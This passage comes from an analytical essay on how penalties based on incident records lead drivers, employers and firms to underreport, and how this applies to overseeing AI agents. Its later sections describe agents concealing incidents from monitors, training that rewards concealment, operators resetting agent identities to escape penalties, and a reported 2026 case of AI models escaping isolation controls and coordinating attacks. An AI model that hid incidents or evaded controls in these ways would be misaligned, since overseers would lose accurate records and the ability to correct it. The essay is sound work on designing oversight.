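An overseer could run a similar test by introducing a longer memory for some agents before others. It would then compare incidents that are hard to hide, such as service outages, with those it mostly learns about from the agents themselves, such as a file overwritten by mistake. Suppose outages fell by 10% and reports of overwritten files fell by 40%. If both types of incident had become rarer at the same rate, the share of overwritten files that agents report would have fallen by a third. Tracking the number and difficulty of the tasks the agents take on would help the overseer detect avoidance.

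### Whether the reform was worth it

Li and Zheng estimate that the reform made the average insured driver better off by about 214 yuan, or $33, a year. About 126 yuan came from voluntary insurance and 88 from the fall in compulsory liability claims.

In the model, the gain from a penalty comes from fewer accidents, and drivers who merely stop claiming add nothing to it. If a driver pays for a 500-yuan dent, the insurer saves 500 yuan and the driver loses 500. The only real saving is the cost of handling the claim. A harsher penalty also makes drivers' spending less predictable, which harms anyone who bought insurance to avoid this. If drivers responded only by hiding accidents, the best penalty in the model would be zero.

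The estimate assumes that competition forces insurers to pass their savings on to drivers. It takes drivers' dislike of risk from another study and sets the unseen cost of unclaimed losses at a quarter of the average claim cost per policy. It leaves out the effort of driving more carefully and the value of any trips people gave up. Leaving these out is justified for a small change in the penalty, since drivers who have already struck the best balance lose almost nothing by shifting it slightly, but it is less convincing for a change that cut accidents by more than a quarter. The estimate also omits harms that insurance doesn't fully pay for, including many of the costs of road deaths, which biases it in the opposite direction.

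Hiding would probably do more harm in AI oversight than in Li and Zheng's model, which leaves out the use of claims to sort drivers by risk. An overseer relies on the incident record to decide which agents to review, so each hidden incident makes that decision worse, whoever pays for the damage.

### Dutch drivers with more or less to lose

Researchers can also look at how the same driver behaves as the cost of a claim changes. Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008) did this in *Better Safe than Sorry?* with records from a Dutch insurer. Their main sample had 123,169 contracts and 23,396 at-fault claims.

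The insurer had 20 classes. New drivers started in class 2 and paid the base premium, while drivers in class 1 paid 120% of it and those in classes 14 to 20 paid 25%. A clean year moved a driver up one class. A claim moved the driver down several, and the effect on next year's premium varied a great deal:

| Current class | Next premium after a clean year | Next premium after one claim | Increase due to the claim |
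|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 90% | 120% | 33% |
| 8 | 45% | 80% | 78% |
| 13 | 25% | 55% | 120% |
| 17 | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 0% |

A driver in class 20 who made one claim fell to class 14 but still paid 25%. The claim could still cost the driver money later, because a second one would now raise premiums more. Abbring and colleagues therefore calculated the total expected cost of a claim in future premiums. For a first claim, this cost was lowest in the bottom classes, highest in the middle and somewhat lower at the top.

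Simply comparing claim rates between classes would not reveal the effect of this incentive, since bad drivers collect in the low classes. The study instead assumed that each driver belonged to one of a few risk types and modeled the driver's claim rate as:

claim rate = λ × exp(−β × V)

Here λ is the driver's underlying risk and V is the expected cost of a claim, measured in annual base premiums. If incentives have no effect, β is zero. Estimates of β ranged from 0.38 to 0.42 with three to five risk types, and the tests clearly rejected zero. Taken literally, a β of 0.4 means raising the cost of a claim by one base premium lowers the claim rate by about a third.

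Drivers might also become more cautious after an accident because it frightened them. The Dutch scheme helps to rule this out as the whole explanation, because fear should make drivers in every class more careful, while the financial incentive to be careful changes differently by class. After a first claim, drivers in the high classes have more to lose from a second, and drivers in the low classes have less.

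This test can't separate care, avoidance and hiding, because all of them lower the claim rate. Abbring and colleagues looked for hiding by comparing the sizes of a driver's first and second claims in the same year. They assumed that care affects how often accidents happen but not how much damage they do. In the high classes, a first claim makes a second more costly, so the reporting threshold should rise and second claims should therefore be larger. Second claims did tend to be larger in the 127 contracts with at least two claims in classes 11 to 20. In the low classes, where second claims should have been smaller, there was no clear difference.

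Withdrawn claims give more direct evidence. The contract required drivers to report every insured loss promptly, but they could withdraw a claim within six months and keep their class. They withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, about 7%. Withdrawals were most common in the middle classes, where a first claim cost the most. If drivers had withdrawn claims only because the damage turned out to be below the deductible, the share withdrawn should have been similar in every class, unless accident sizes differed between classes.

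The 7% excludes drivers who never filed, so it doesn't measure all hiding. But it shows that some drivers who had already reported an accident removed it from the record when that saved them money. An operator that disputes valid flags only when an agent is about to regain light review would be doing much the same.

### Why some studies found no effect

In 2003, Abbring, Chiappori and the economist Jean Pinquet tested French insurance records and found no evidence of moral hazard. Under the French scheme, each claim raised the cost of the next one, so if drivers responded to the incentive, they would make fewer claims after an accident. But drivers with a past claim are also more likely to be bad drivers, who will have more accidents in the future. Researchers have to account for these differences between drivers to detect the effect of the incentive.

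The French test did this by studying the timing of claims among drivers with the same number of claims. As Vukina and Nestic point out, very few contracts had more than one claim, which made the results imprecise. Failing to detect an effect in such data is weak evidence that there is none.

Abbring and colleagues had the same difficulty with similar tests on the Dutch data. Of 111,394 contracts observed for a full year, only 278 had two or more claims. One test took the contracts with exactly two claims and measured how often the wait for the first was longer than the gap between the two. Without moral hazard, the share should be 50%. With moral hazard, it should be higher in the low classes, where drivers have less to lose after the first claim, and lower in the high classes.

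The results were 53.2% for classes 1 to 10 and 52.5% for classes 11 to 20, with standard errors of 4.2 and 4.5 percentage points. A test this imprecise would usually have missed a true figure of 55% for the low classes. Some comparisons that combined the very lowest and very highest classes were statistically significant, but most of the timing tests were not. The stronger result came from the model of claim rates, which used the whole sample but needed more assumptions.

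Tests of this kind can also pick up effects unrelated to premiums. Li and Zheng cite evidence that drivers become more cautious after a near miss. They also say an earlier test in one Chinese city may have overstated the effect of higher penalties. When the penalties rose, the city's insurers also had to start sharing claims data, so drivers could no longer escape a bad record by changing companies.

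Vukina and Nestic studied 96,433 Croatian policies from 2009 and concluded that people drive more safely when accidents cost them more. But they observed only claims, and a driver could keep a small accident off the record by paying the victim, so their results could reflect hiding as well as safer driving. Their method also assumes that the policyholder's age and sex have no direct effect on accidents in the current year. This is a strong assumption, though they defend it by noting that several family members often share a car.

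These studies thus disagree less than they seem to. The French test and most of the Dutch timing tests were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, while the Chinese study had far more data and an outside change in the penalty. It gives the best evidence that penalties based on the record can reduce both accidents and reporting.

### Estimating what the record leaves out

Walhin and Paris describe a way for an insurer to estimate the true number of accidents from its records when drivers hide small losses. They assume that some drivers report everything, while the others report only losses above their reporting threshold.

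The insurer starts with a guess at the average threshold and an assumed shape for the distribution of losses. It fits that shape to the recorded claims and compares the number of small claims with the number it would expect if nobody hid any. In the worked example, the threshold settles at about 47.6. Only 13 of the 74 recorded claims (17.6%) are smaller than that, but under the fitted distribution, 42.8% of all losses would be. The ratio of these percentages, 41%, is the estimated share of drivers who report everything.

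The insurer next finds the true accident rate for each type of driver. It tries a rate, calculates which accidents drivers would hide at that rate, and checks whether the remaining claims match the record. The new rates imply a new average threshold, so the insurer repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. In the example, this took four rounds.

| Type of driver | Share of drivers | Recorded claims per year | Estimated accidents per year | Difference |
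|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low risk | 56% | 0.055 | 0.064 | 17% |
| Medium risk | 41% | 0.246 | 0.362 | 47% |
| High risk | 2% | 0.956 | 1.111 | 16% |

The correction is largest for medium-risk drivers. High-risk drivers spend most of their time near the most expensive level, where another claim can't raise their premiums much. An overseer who relied on the uncorrected record would underestimate every group's incident rate, with the largest percentage error for medium-risk drivers.

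Overall, drivers in the example hide about 27% of accidents. These are mostly small, so the insurer's expected cost per driver would rise by only 3% if drivers reported every accident. The claim sizes are invented for teaching, so these percentages are not estimates for real drivers. *Ex Post Moral Hazard in Automobile Insurance Markets with Experience Rating* (Gong, 2017) fitted a model of care and claiming to real policy records from China and found a similar pattern. Drivers there left an estimated 24% of accidents unreported, but these made up only about 5% of losses. The average unreported accident therefore cost about a sixth as much as the average reported one.

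Walhin and Paris acknowledge that the estimated share of honest reporters depends on the assumed distribution of losses. If small accidents are rarer than the assumed curve implies, the method will wrongly count their absence as hiding. They also make a slip in interpreting the 41%, which is the share of recorded claims that come from drivers who report everything. Those drivers file more claims each, so they must make up less than 41% of all drivers.

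Park, Kim and Ahn (2018), in *Does hunger for bonuses drive the dependence between claim frequency and severity?*, show that hiding can also create a link between how many claims drivers make and how large those claims are, even if the number and size of their accidents are unrelated. The link varies between bonus classes. If an overseer noticed that frequently flagged agents had milder incidents, selective reporting might be the cause.

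The size-based correction would be hard to apply to AI agents. The incidents they have most reason to hide are not necessarily small, so hiding them might not leave an obvious gap among the small incidents on record.

With two sources of flags, the overseer can use the overlap between them instead. Suppose an agent reports 90 of its own incidents, and a monitor independently catches 50, of which the agent reported 30. The agent reported 60% of the incidents the monitor caught. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, there were 90/0.6 = 150 in total. The two sources together found 110 different incidents, so both missed about 40. But this estimate is too low if the agent is more likely to report incidents that it expects the monitor to catch.

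## Underreporting by employers and regulated firms

The operator of an AI agent resembles an employer or a polluting firm more than a driver. When a worker breaks an arm or a shop sells toys containing a banned chemical, most of the harm falls on the worker or the customers, not the firm. The firm often decides what goes into its own record, and a clean record can bring fewer inspections or lower insurance premiums.

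### When a low injury rate ended the inspection

US employers must keep a log of work injuries that need more than first aid. In late 1981, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began using these logs to decide which factories to inspect fully. On arriving, an inspector calculated the factory's yearly rate of injuries that led to days off or restricted work, per 100 full-time workers. If the rate was below the average for manufacturing, the inspector left without seeing the factory floor. About half of OSHA's targeted safety inspections in fiscal year 1984 ended this way, according to *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

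The reward for leaving out an injury depended on how close the factory's injury rate was to the average. Suppose the average is 4.2 injuries per 100 workers. A factory with 100 workers and five injuries can get below the average and end the inspection by leaving out one. A factory of the same size with 12 injuries would have to leave out eight.

Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries in Manufacturing*, tested whether the rule lowered reported injury rates, using 1979 to 1985 data on 3,059 plants from a yearly government survey. The rule applied to high-hazard industries, but some states ran their own safety programs and did not adopt it. Ruser and Smith could therefore compare high-hazard plants under the rule with similar plants in those states and with plants in low-hazard industries. A nationwide change, such as a recession,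 would tend to affect all of these groups.

Reported injury rates fell by 5% to 14% at plants potentially subject to the rule, depending on the statistical model. OSHA had not inspected any of the plants in the sample, so the fall was not a response to an inspection.

This comparison measures the effect of the rule, but it can't distinguish a drop in injuries from a drop in recording. A plant could get below the average by putting guards on its machines or by leaving injuries out of the log. GAO cites the study as evidence of underreporting of up to 7%, but adds that Ruser and Smith acknowledged some of the drop might be real, because the rule drew attention to safety.

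The rule also gave plants no reason to hide their mildest injuries, because an injury that caused no lost working time did not count toward the rate. A plant trying to avoid inspection had to leave out a more serious injury or record it as less serious than it was. In the Chinese car insurance reform, by contrast, drivers mostly hid small losses.

### What the logs left out

In 1987, OSHA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics rebuilt the injury logs of about 200 factories in Massachusetts and Missouri from medical records, compensation reports and interviews with workers. Inspectors found that the factories had left out about 25% of the injuries that counted toward their injury rates.

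If the entire drop that Ruser and Smith found was underreporting, the rule would account for between a fifth and a little over half of this gap. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different plants, but it suggests that much of the underreporting had other causes.

Confusion about the rules was one cause of underreporting. About 36% of the employers left out some injuries, and the same share listed injuries they didn't have to record. Of the 70 employers who left injuries out, 31 made both kinds of mistake. GAO also found that some firms had untrained staff keep the log and didn't check their work. Some managers may have left injuries out to do better in performance reviews or company safety contests, which OSHA did not run. At 9% of the factories, the omissions either were deliberate, cut the injury rate significantly, or brought it below the average.

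These inspections took about 40 hours, compared with 10 for a typical one, because inspectors had to rebuild the employer's log. Inspectors found recordkeeping violations at 75% of these employers, compared with 8% in OSHA inspections overall. An overseer who only glances at an AI agent's record could likewise conclude that it is accurate when it isn't.

In 1986, OSHA began fully inspecting every tenth factory on its list, whatever its injury rate. This is a version of the minimum inspection rate discussed earlier. GAO examined 148 of these inspections. Leaving aside 26 factories that had no log, the results were:

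| Recorded injury rate | Factories | At least one serious violation | Five or more | Average number of serious violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At or above average | 72 | 76% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Below average | 50 | 60% | 16% | 2.1 |

The record helped identify the more dangerous factories, but most factories with good records also had serious violations. Inspectors would have missed those violations under the original rule.

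These violations do not show that the factories had hidden injuries, because a dangerous factory can report every injury and still have a low injury rate over a short period. For example, a factory with 50 workers that is twice as dangerous as average would average 4.2 injuries a year, but in about one year in five it would have two or fewer by chance, which is below the average for a factory of its size.

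GAO found cases in which a false record probably kept inspectors away. In 1986, OSHA fined a meat-packing company $690,000 for recordkeeping violations. The company had twice avoided a full inspection because its recorded injury rate was low. In March 1988, OSHA told inspectors to walk through the hazardous areas of every factory they visited.

### Setting the cutoff after firms report

From 1999, OSHA used a system that was harder to game. It chose individual workplaces for inspection based on the injury rates they reported, but set the cutoff only after receiving those rates. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces just above and below the cutoff. They estimated that an inspection lowered the rate of injuries involving days off, restricted work or a job transfer by about 20% in the following calendar year.

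Those injury rates also came from employers, so Li and Singleton considered whether inspected firms had become less honest. They found no unusual cluster of workplaces just below the cutoff. When inspectors returned to workplaces within a year, they cited fewer than 0.4% for recordkeeping violations.

Neither finding rules out underreporting. When the cutoff is set later, a firm can't aim for a rate just below it, and leaving out one particular injury no longer brings a large reward. But the firm still has a reason to report fewer injuries, because a lower rate makes an inspection less likely. If many firms underreported for this reason, their rates wouldn't cluster at any particular value. The low citation rate is also weak evidence of accurate reporting, because ordinary inspections in the 1980s missed many errors.

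### Injuries that never become claims

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages after a work injury. Many schemes use *experience rating*, which raises an employer's premium when its workers make more claims. Because a claim then costs the employer money while benefiting the worker, it matters which of them stops a claim.

Saunders, Cardoso and O'Grady (2020), in *Estimates of the Nature and Extent of Claim Suppression*, surveyed 699 people in British Columbia, Canada, who said they had suffered a work injury or illness in the previous three years. Among those who lost at least two days of work, 53.7% did not claim benefits, though some may not have been entitled to them.

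The most common reason, given by 40.1% of these workers, was not knowing they could claim or how to do it. Another 35.9% thought claiming wasn't worth the time. Only 14.3% mentioned pressure, including pressure from colleagues.

*Claim suppression* means that an employer discourages a worker from reporting an injury or claiming benefits. How common it appears depends on the question asked. Of the 699 workers, 26 (3.7%) lost at least two days of work and did not claim because they feared getting into trouble or their employer pressed them not to. These 26 were about 12% of the workers who lost that much time and did not claim. Counting workers whether or not they went on to claim, 91 (13%) said their employer had asked them not to report lost time or had threatened them with consequences. A similar survey in Manitoba found that 40.2% of workers who lost at least two days did not claim, and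 put suppression at 11.5%.

About a third of the workers who described suppression also said their employer helped them file the report. Saunders and colleagues note that in some cases senior managers may not have approved of the pressure. A company can therefore have an honest reporting policy that some of its supervisors undermine.

Employers can also keep an injury out of the record without threats, by continuing to pay the worker. More than a quarter of the workers who lost two or more days received their usual pay from the employer or a sick-leave plan. Workers who are still paid have less reason to file a claim, much as an accident victim has less reason to contact the insurer once the driver has paid for the repairs.

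Employers can also report an injury but not the lost time. Saunders and colleagues had staff at the province's compensation board review 1,043 claims recorded as involving no time off. Between 4.1% and 12.1% contained signs that the worker had missed work. An overseer who gives serious incidents more penalty points would face the same problem if operators could choose the severity rating.

Bonuses for accident-free work may lead workers to pressure one another not to report injuries. Among employers that workers accused of suppression, 40.7% offered such bonuses, compared with 6.4% of other employers. The bonuses may not have caused the suppression, since an employer anxious about its record might use both. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a review of 20 US studies by Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), describes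 a survey of carpenter apprentices in which safety bonuses were associated with more reporting, and disciplining injured workers with less.

The Canadian figures cover every kind of pressure, so they do not show how much comes from experience rating. But they suggest that lower premiums for a clean record are not the main reason injuries go unclaimed, since most workers who did not file a claim gave reasons unrelated to their employer's wishes.

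### Whether severe injuries are hidden less

Across the studies that Kyung and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 91% of workers did not report their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because the studies counted different things. The highest figure is for nursing home workers who did not file compensation claims for low back pain, and the lowest is for carpenter apprentices who did not tell management about an injury of any kind.

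In one of the studies, 68% of Michigan workers whose doctors had identified work-related pain did not claim compensation. The share fell to 45% among those who lost time from work and 27% among those who missed more than a week. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* reports a similar pattern in a 2010 Australian national survey, in which 35.9% of injured workers received compensation, compared with 80% of those who lost more than a week of work.

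Workers' compensation pays more for longer absences, so workers, like drivers, have more reason to report large losses than small ones. An AI agent's operator usually lacks this incentive.

Workers may also fear for their jobs. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites research in which 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at organizations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% at those with a good one. It also cites evidence from Italy and the United States that underreporting rises with job insecurity. An operator's staff could hide an agent's mistakes for similar reasons, even if the overseer's penalties were mild.

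Records with no direct payment attached can be even less complete. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that matched individual cases in six US states. Compensation systems missed more than 180,000 injuries that caused lost working time, and the government's survey of employers missed almost 340,000. About 69,000 were in neither. Employers' individual survey answers are confidential, so fear of the survey itself probably doesn't explain the omissions. But the answers come from the same logs that OSHA inspectors read, so injuries left out to hide them from inspectors would be missing from the survey too.

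### Hospital admissions in Michigan

Since September 2015, Michigan employers have had to tell the state's safety agency within 24 hours if a worker stays overnight in hospital because of a sudden work injury or illness. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) checked these reports against records from the state's 134 hospitals for 2016 to 2018. Both sources excluded motor vehicle injuries.

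Employers reported 1,260 of the cases and hospitals reported 2,238, with 611 appearing in both sources. Employers had reported 43.6% of the 2,887 cases in the two sources combined.

This percentage leaves out cases that neither source recorded. The overlap method from the previous section gives a lower figure of 27%, since employers reported 611 of the hospitals' 2,238 cases. If they reported the same share of all cases, there were about 4,600 in total. The true share could be even lower, because the hospital system found many of its cases through workers' compensation, and an employer that discouraged a claim might also fail to report the injury. However, if Reilly and colleagues failed to match some reports of the same worker, that would make this estimate too low.

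Employers did not report most of the injuries in the hospital records, although all were serious enough for admission. Severity made only a modest difference to whether employers reported an injury. Workers whose injuries were reported stayed in hospital for an average of 5.6 days, compared with 4.3 for the others. Employers reported 47% of known crushing injuries but only 36% of head injuries.

The study does not establish why employers underreported. Companies with ten or fewer employees were less likely to report, and those with at least 250 were more likely, as one would expect if small firms didn't know the rule. Employers also sent in 257 reports that the rule did not require, including heart attacks and traffic injuries, which suggests confusion about what it covered. But they had a reason not to report as well, because a report could bring an inspector within about a month, whereas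 inspections based on hospital records could take up to six months.

Inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces and found that 53% had not corrected the hazard. A single missing report can therefore leave other workers exposed to the same hazard.

### Firms that inspect themselves

Environmental agencies often rely on firms to report their own violations. *The Enforcement Of Pollution Control Laws* (Helland, 1998) proposes that firms do this to show regulators they are willing to cooperate. It also finds that the penalty period after a violation lasts only one quarter of a year, so firms may lose fairly little by admitting one.

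The studies of air-pollution enforcement discussed earlier assumed that plants reported their violations accurately because the penalties for deceit were severe. A randomized experiment in Norway casts doubt on whether that assumption holds more widely. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, studied about 2,000 firms importing goods that might contain hazardous substances, such as toys and electronics. The environmental agency randomly chose some firms for a visit and others for a self-audit. Both groups answered the same questions, but an official filled in the form during a visit, while firms doing a self-audit completed it themselves and mailed it back.

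The agency carried out 114 visits and assigned 420 self-audits between 2007 and 2010. It found at least one violation at 54% of the firms it visited but at only 30% of those that audited themselves. Since the agency assigned the audits at random, the two groups should have had similar shares of violators. Self-audits therefore missed 44% of the firms in violation, or more if the visits also missed some.

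Telle could not determine whether firms were less likely to hide more serious violations, because the agency didn't record how serious each one was. The gap also doesn't prove that firms hid violations deliberately. Some may not have understood the rules, and an official may notice things that a firm's staff overlook.

Even so, firms had only a weak incentive to be honest. The agency visited only about 50 of the 2,000 firms a year, or 2.5%. By the earlier inequality for hiding, if the chance of discovery is 2.5%, the extra penalty must be at least 39 times what a firm loses by admitting the violation to deter hiding. Some firms were more likely to be visited than others, but even a severe penalty for deceit could easily have been too small. Immunity programs instead reduce what a firm loses by admitting a violation.

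Telling firms to expect closer monitoring had no clear effect. The agency sent a random group of firms a letter announcing more frequent audits. Later audits found violations at 41% of these firms and 33% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The letter may have had no effect, especially since the agency usually warned violators before penalizing them. But if it made some firms more careful and others more honest, those changes would have pushed recorded violations in opposite directions.

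Actual audits had a larger effect. Auditors found violations at 26% of firms that had been audited the year before, compared with 41% of firms that had not. The drop was 28 percentage points after a visit from officials and 12 after a self-audit. Telle interprets this as better compliance, but most of the audits were self-audits, so some firms may instead have learned which answers caused trouble. A better test would compare only the firms that officials visited in the second year, because those firms did not fill in their own forms.

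## Whose record it is when the agent is an AI

A driver is one person who keeps the same record for years and pays a higher premium after a claim. But one AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, under different instructions and for different companies, and an operator can replace any copy overnight. An overseer therefore has to decide whose record a flag goes on.

### What a flag can count against

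*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for "instances" of an AI system, similar to the tail numbers that link each plane to its history of incidents and maintenance. An instance is a user together with a history of interaction, such as one chat session. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish between the trained model, the configured agent (the model plus its instructions, tools and permissions) and the running process. An overseer could keep a record for any of these, or for the company behind them.

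| The record belongs to | What a flag helps predict | Who bears the cost of stricter review |
|---|---|---|
| A session | The rest of that session, for example if the agent is stuck on a task | The current user |
| A running copy | Its later work, if it keeps memories or stays in the same setting | Whoever relies on that copy |
| A configured agent | Every copy with the same instructions and tools | The operator |
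| A model version | Every agent built on that version, allowing for differences in setting | All operators that use it, and the developer if they switch to another model |
| The operating company | Its other agents and their successors, if it sets them up and supervises them in the same way | The company, including teams whose agents had no incidents |

Many companies could not keep most of these records today. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share one key, a flag against the key doesn't identify which one had the incident.

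The unit that is best for predicting incidents may be the wrong one for deterring them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to a responsible human, while "thick" identification picks out an AI agent with stable goals of its own, so that a penalty can influence it directly. They argue that a penalty won't deter the AI that misbehaved if it falls on a different one. They propose legal entities that humans own and AIs run, and expect the AIs in charge to avoid penalties because they need the entity's money and computing power. This assumes that the AIs have lasting goals that those resources serve, an assumption that isn't needed if the record is tied to the operator.

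### One model, many copies

Copies of a model share *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so one copy's failure is evidence about all of them.

Suppose that one model version in five is careless. Each copy of a careless version gets a flag in 20% of weeks, and each copy of a careful version in 5%. An overseer watches 100 copies of a new version for a week, and 20 of them get a flag. If the overseer scores each copy separately, each flagged copy has a 50% chance of being careless, and each of the other 80 has a 17% chance, so those 80 would stay under light review. If the overseer pools the flags, the odds that the whole version is careless are almost 300,000 to 1.

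That figure assumes the copies' incidents are independent, which they may not be. If one faulty tool caused all 20 flags, the flags are closer to one piece of evidence. Copies can also influence one another. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on separate tasks shared discoveries on an improvised message board and adopted one another's goals.

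OpenAI directed its response at a model version, quarantining the weights of the model mainly responsible. But the task mattered too. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 test problems (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An overseer who recorded only which model was involved would miss this pattern.

How much a copy's own record adds depends on how much the copies differ. Actuaries would combine the two flag rates:

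estimate = Z × copy's own rate + (1 − Z) × version's rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of weeks on the copy's record, and k is the average week-to-week variance of a copy's flags divided by the variance of the true flag rates across copies. Suppose the average flag rate is 5%. If the copies' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, k is about 474, so a copy's own record should get equal weight only after about nine years. If different instructions and tools raise the standard deviation to five points, k falls to 18 weeks.

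A shared score must also account for the number of copies. With 100 careful copies, the chance of a week without any flag is only 0.6%, so a rule that required heavy review after any flag would keep it in place almost permanently. The score should count flags per task or per copy instead.

Pooling also changes incentives. In the opening example, a flag led to six hours of extra review. If 50 companies use the same model version and share that review equally, the company responsible for the incident does about seven minutes of it, so it has little reason to hide the flag or to prevent the next one. The developer could lose all 50 companies as customers, so it has more reason both to fix the model and to keep flags out of the record. If one company runs 100 copies and every flag puts all of them under heavy review, a single flag adds 600 hours of review for that company.

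An overseer can avoid much of this conflict by storing the session, configuration, model version and operator with each flag. It can then use the pooled record to decide where reviewers should look, while placing most of the penalty on the operator that could have prevented the incident.

### Starting again with a clean record

A record deters only if its owner can't easily abandon it. Suppose a flag brings four weeks of heavy review, as in the earlier rule, and new agents start under light review. After a flag, an operator can retire the agent, launch an identical copy under a new name and avoid all four weeks. If new agents start with two weeks of heavy review, the switch still saves two weeks, so they would have to start with four to remove the gain.

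A flag can therefore never be much worse than a fresh start. Easy resets reduce the penalty, which weakens both the motive to hide incidents and the motive to be careful.

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) analyzes this problem for people on the internet. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player who takes advantage of a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but players can get a new name for free.

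With permanent names, players can punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else. With free names, a player can misbehave and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes takes advantage, just often enough to make a new name unattractive. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each period, the established player has to take advantage in about 58% of these meetings.

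The average payoff per period is then:

1 − α / (2 − α)

where α is the share of players who leave each period. The loss is about 5% if α is 0.1 and 14% if α is 0.25. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Honest newcomers have to bear some cost as long as names are free, and the cost is larger where players come and go quickly.

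A four-week probation is a serious drawback for AI agents, which may not last long. An agent that runs for 26 weeks would spend 15% of that time on probation, and one that runs for three weeks would never finish it. Microsoft's trust score has the opposite weakness, because an agent that has fallen to 400 points could return to the default 500 by registering again, unless something ties its new identity to the old one.

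An entry fee is another option, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where a trusted intermediary gives each person only one name per community. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar system for AI, with at most one root credential per person and a visible link from each agent to the person behind it. A company could then launch as many agents as it liked, but their flags would all count toward one record.

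Without such a link, people do exploit identities that are easy to create. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, an open standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. Most registered identities were placeholders, and the study found widespread use of multiple identities to manipulate reputations on all three blockchains it covered. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once and start again. A good reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also brings in more business and so more to steal. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can make honesty the better choice, though it also makes honest work more expensive.

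Resetting an agent's record can be legitimate. If a developer releases a new version that fixes the cause of past incidents, the old record overstates the risk. If the new version still inherits every flag, the developer gains less from the fix. One compromise is to carry the record over until a test shows that the problem is gone, much as the US air-pollution rules kept a plant in high priority status until it had resolved its violations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to signal material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, so that others know to verify it again.

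### When only the instructions change

An agent can also change while its name and weights stay the same. Many agents read *skill files*, written instructions for particular tasks that people or the agents themselves can edit. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) presents a way to score these edits.

Their method uses a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It subtracts the old file's numbers from the new file's, then uses a regression to estimate how far the edit pushes the agent toward a given trait. They tested one trait, seeking sensitive data such as passwords. They took 63 public skill files and wrote altered versions that clearly strengthened or weakened this trait, which gave them 68 pairs.

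For each of the 68 pairs, the method used a regression fitted to the other 67, and it got the direction of the change right for 91.2% of them. A set of keyword rules was right for 63.2%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, was right for all 68, but Leshin and colleagues argue that their method is faster and easier to audit, and always gives the same score for the same edit.

An overseer could use such a score to decide how much of an agent's record still applies. A harmless edit would leave the record intact, but the overseer would review the agent more closely for a time after a large shift toward seeking data. Each check could include a digital fingerprint of the last version checked, to prevent gaps.

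However, the test pairs all contained deliberate changes to the trait, whereas most real edits are routine, so the tests did not measure how many false alarms the method would raise in daily use. The method also needs an earlier version to compare against, so someone has to review each new skill file by hand. An operator acting in bad faith could submit fake files or leave some out.

### Four routes from a score to hiding

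A penalty score could lead to hidden incidents in four ways, which require very different things of the AI.

The agent itself might hide incidents to protect its record. To do this, it has to know or guess that flags lead to closer review, be able to influence what gets recorded, and have a goal that closer review would obstruct, such as autonomy for its own sake or finishing a task without interruption. It doesn't need to remember past incidents if its instructions include its current score. But a copy that ends with its session, like an agent about to be retired, has little to lose from a bad record unless it cares about later copies or the project. Withholding the score from the agent would weaken this incentive, but it would also weaken any deterrence that works through the agent's own reasoning.

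Training can lead an agent to hide incidents without any such reasoning. Suppose a developer subtracts one point of reward for each flag, and monitors catch 20% of the incidents that an agent doesn't report. After an incident, a self-report lowers the reward by one point, while silence lowers it by 0.2 points on average. If the agent sometimes stays silent during training, it will learn to do so more often. The agent doesn't need memory, knowledge of the score or a stake in autonomy. It is enough that flags lower the reward, directly or by cutting a task short, and that the agent has chances to report or conceal incidents.

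OpenAI's investigation shows that training can reinforce conduct nobody wanted. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some were rewarded after doing so. The rewards were for completing tasks, not for avoiding flags, so this isn't an example of training an agent to hide.

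Operators can also accidentally select for hiding. Suppose one configuration has 10 incidents a month, all of them recorded, and another has 14, of which only seven are recorded. An operator who keeps the configuration with fewer recorded incidents will choose the second, although it is less safe. This can happen whenever configurations differ in the share of their incidents that gets recorded and operators choose between them by counting recorded incidents, even if the agent doesn't respond to the score.

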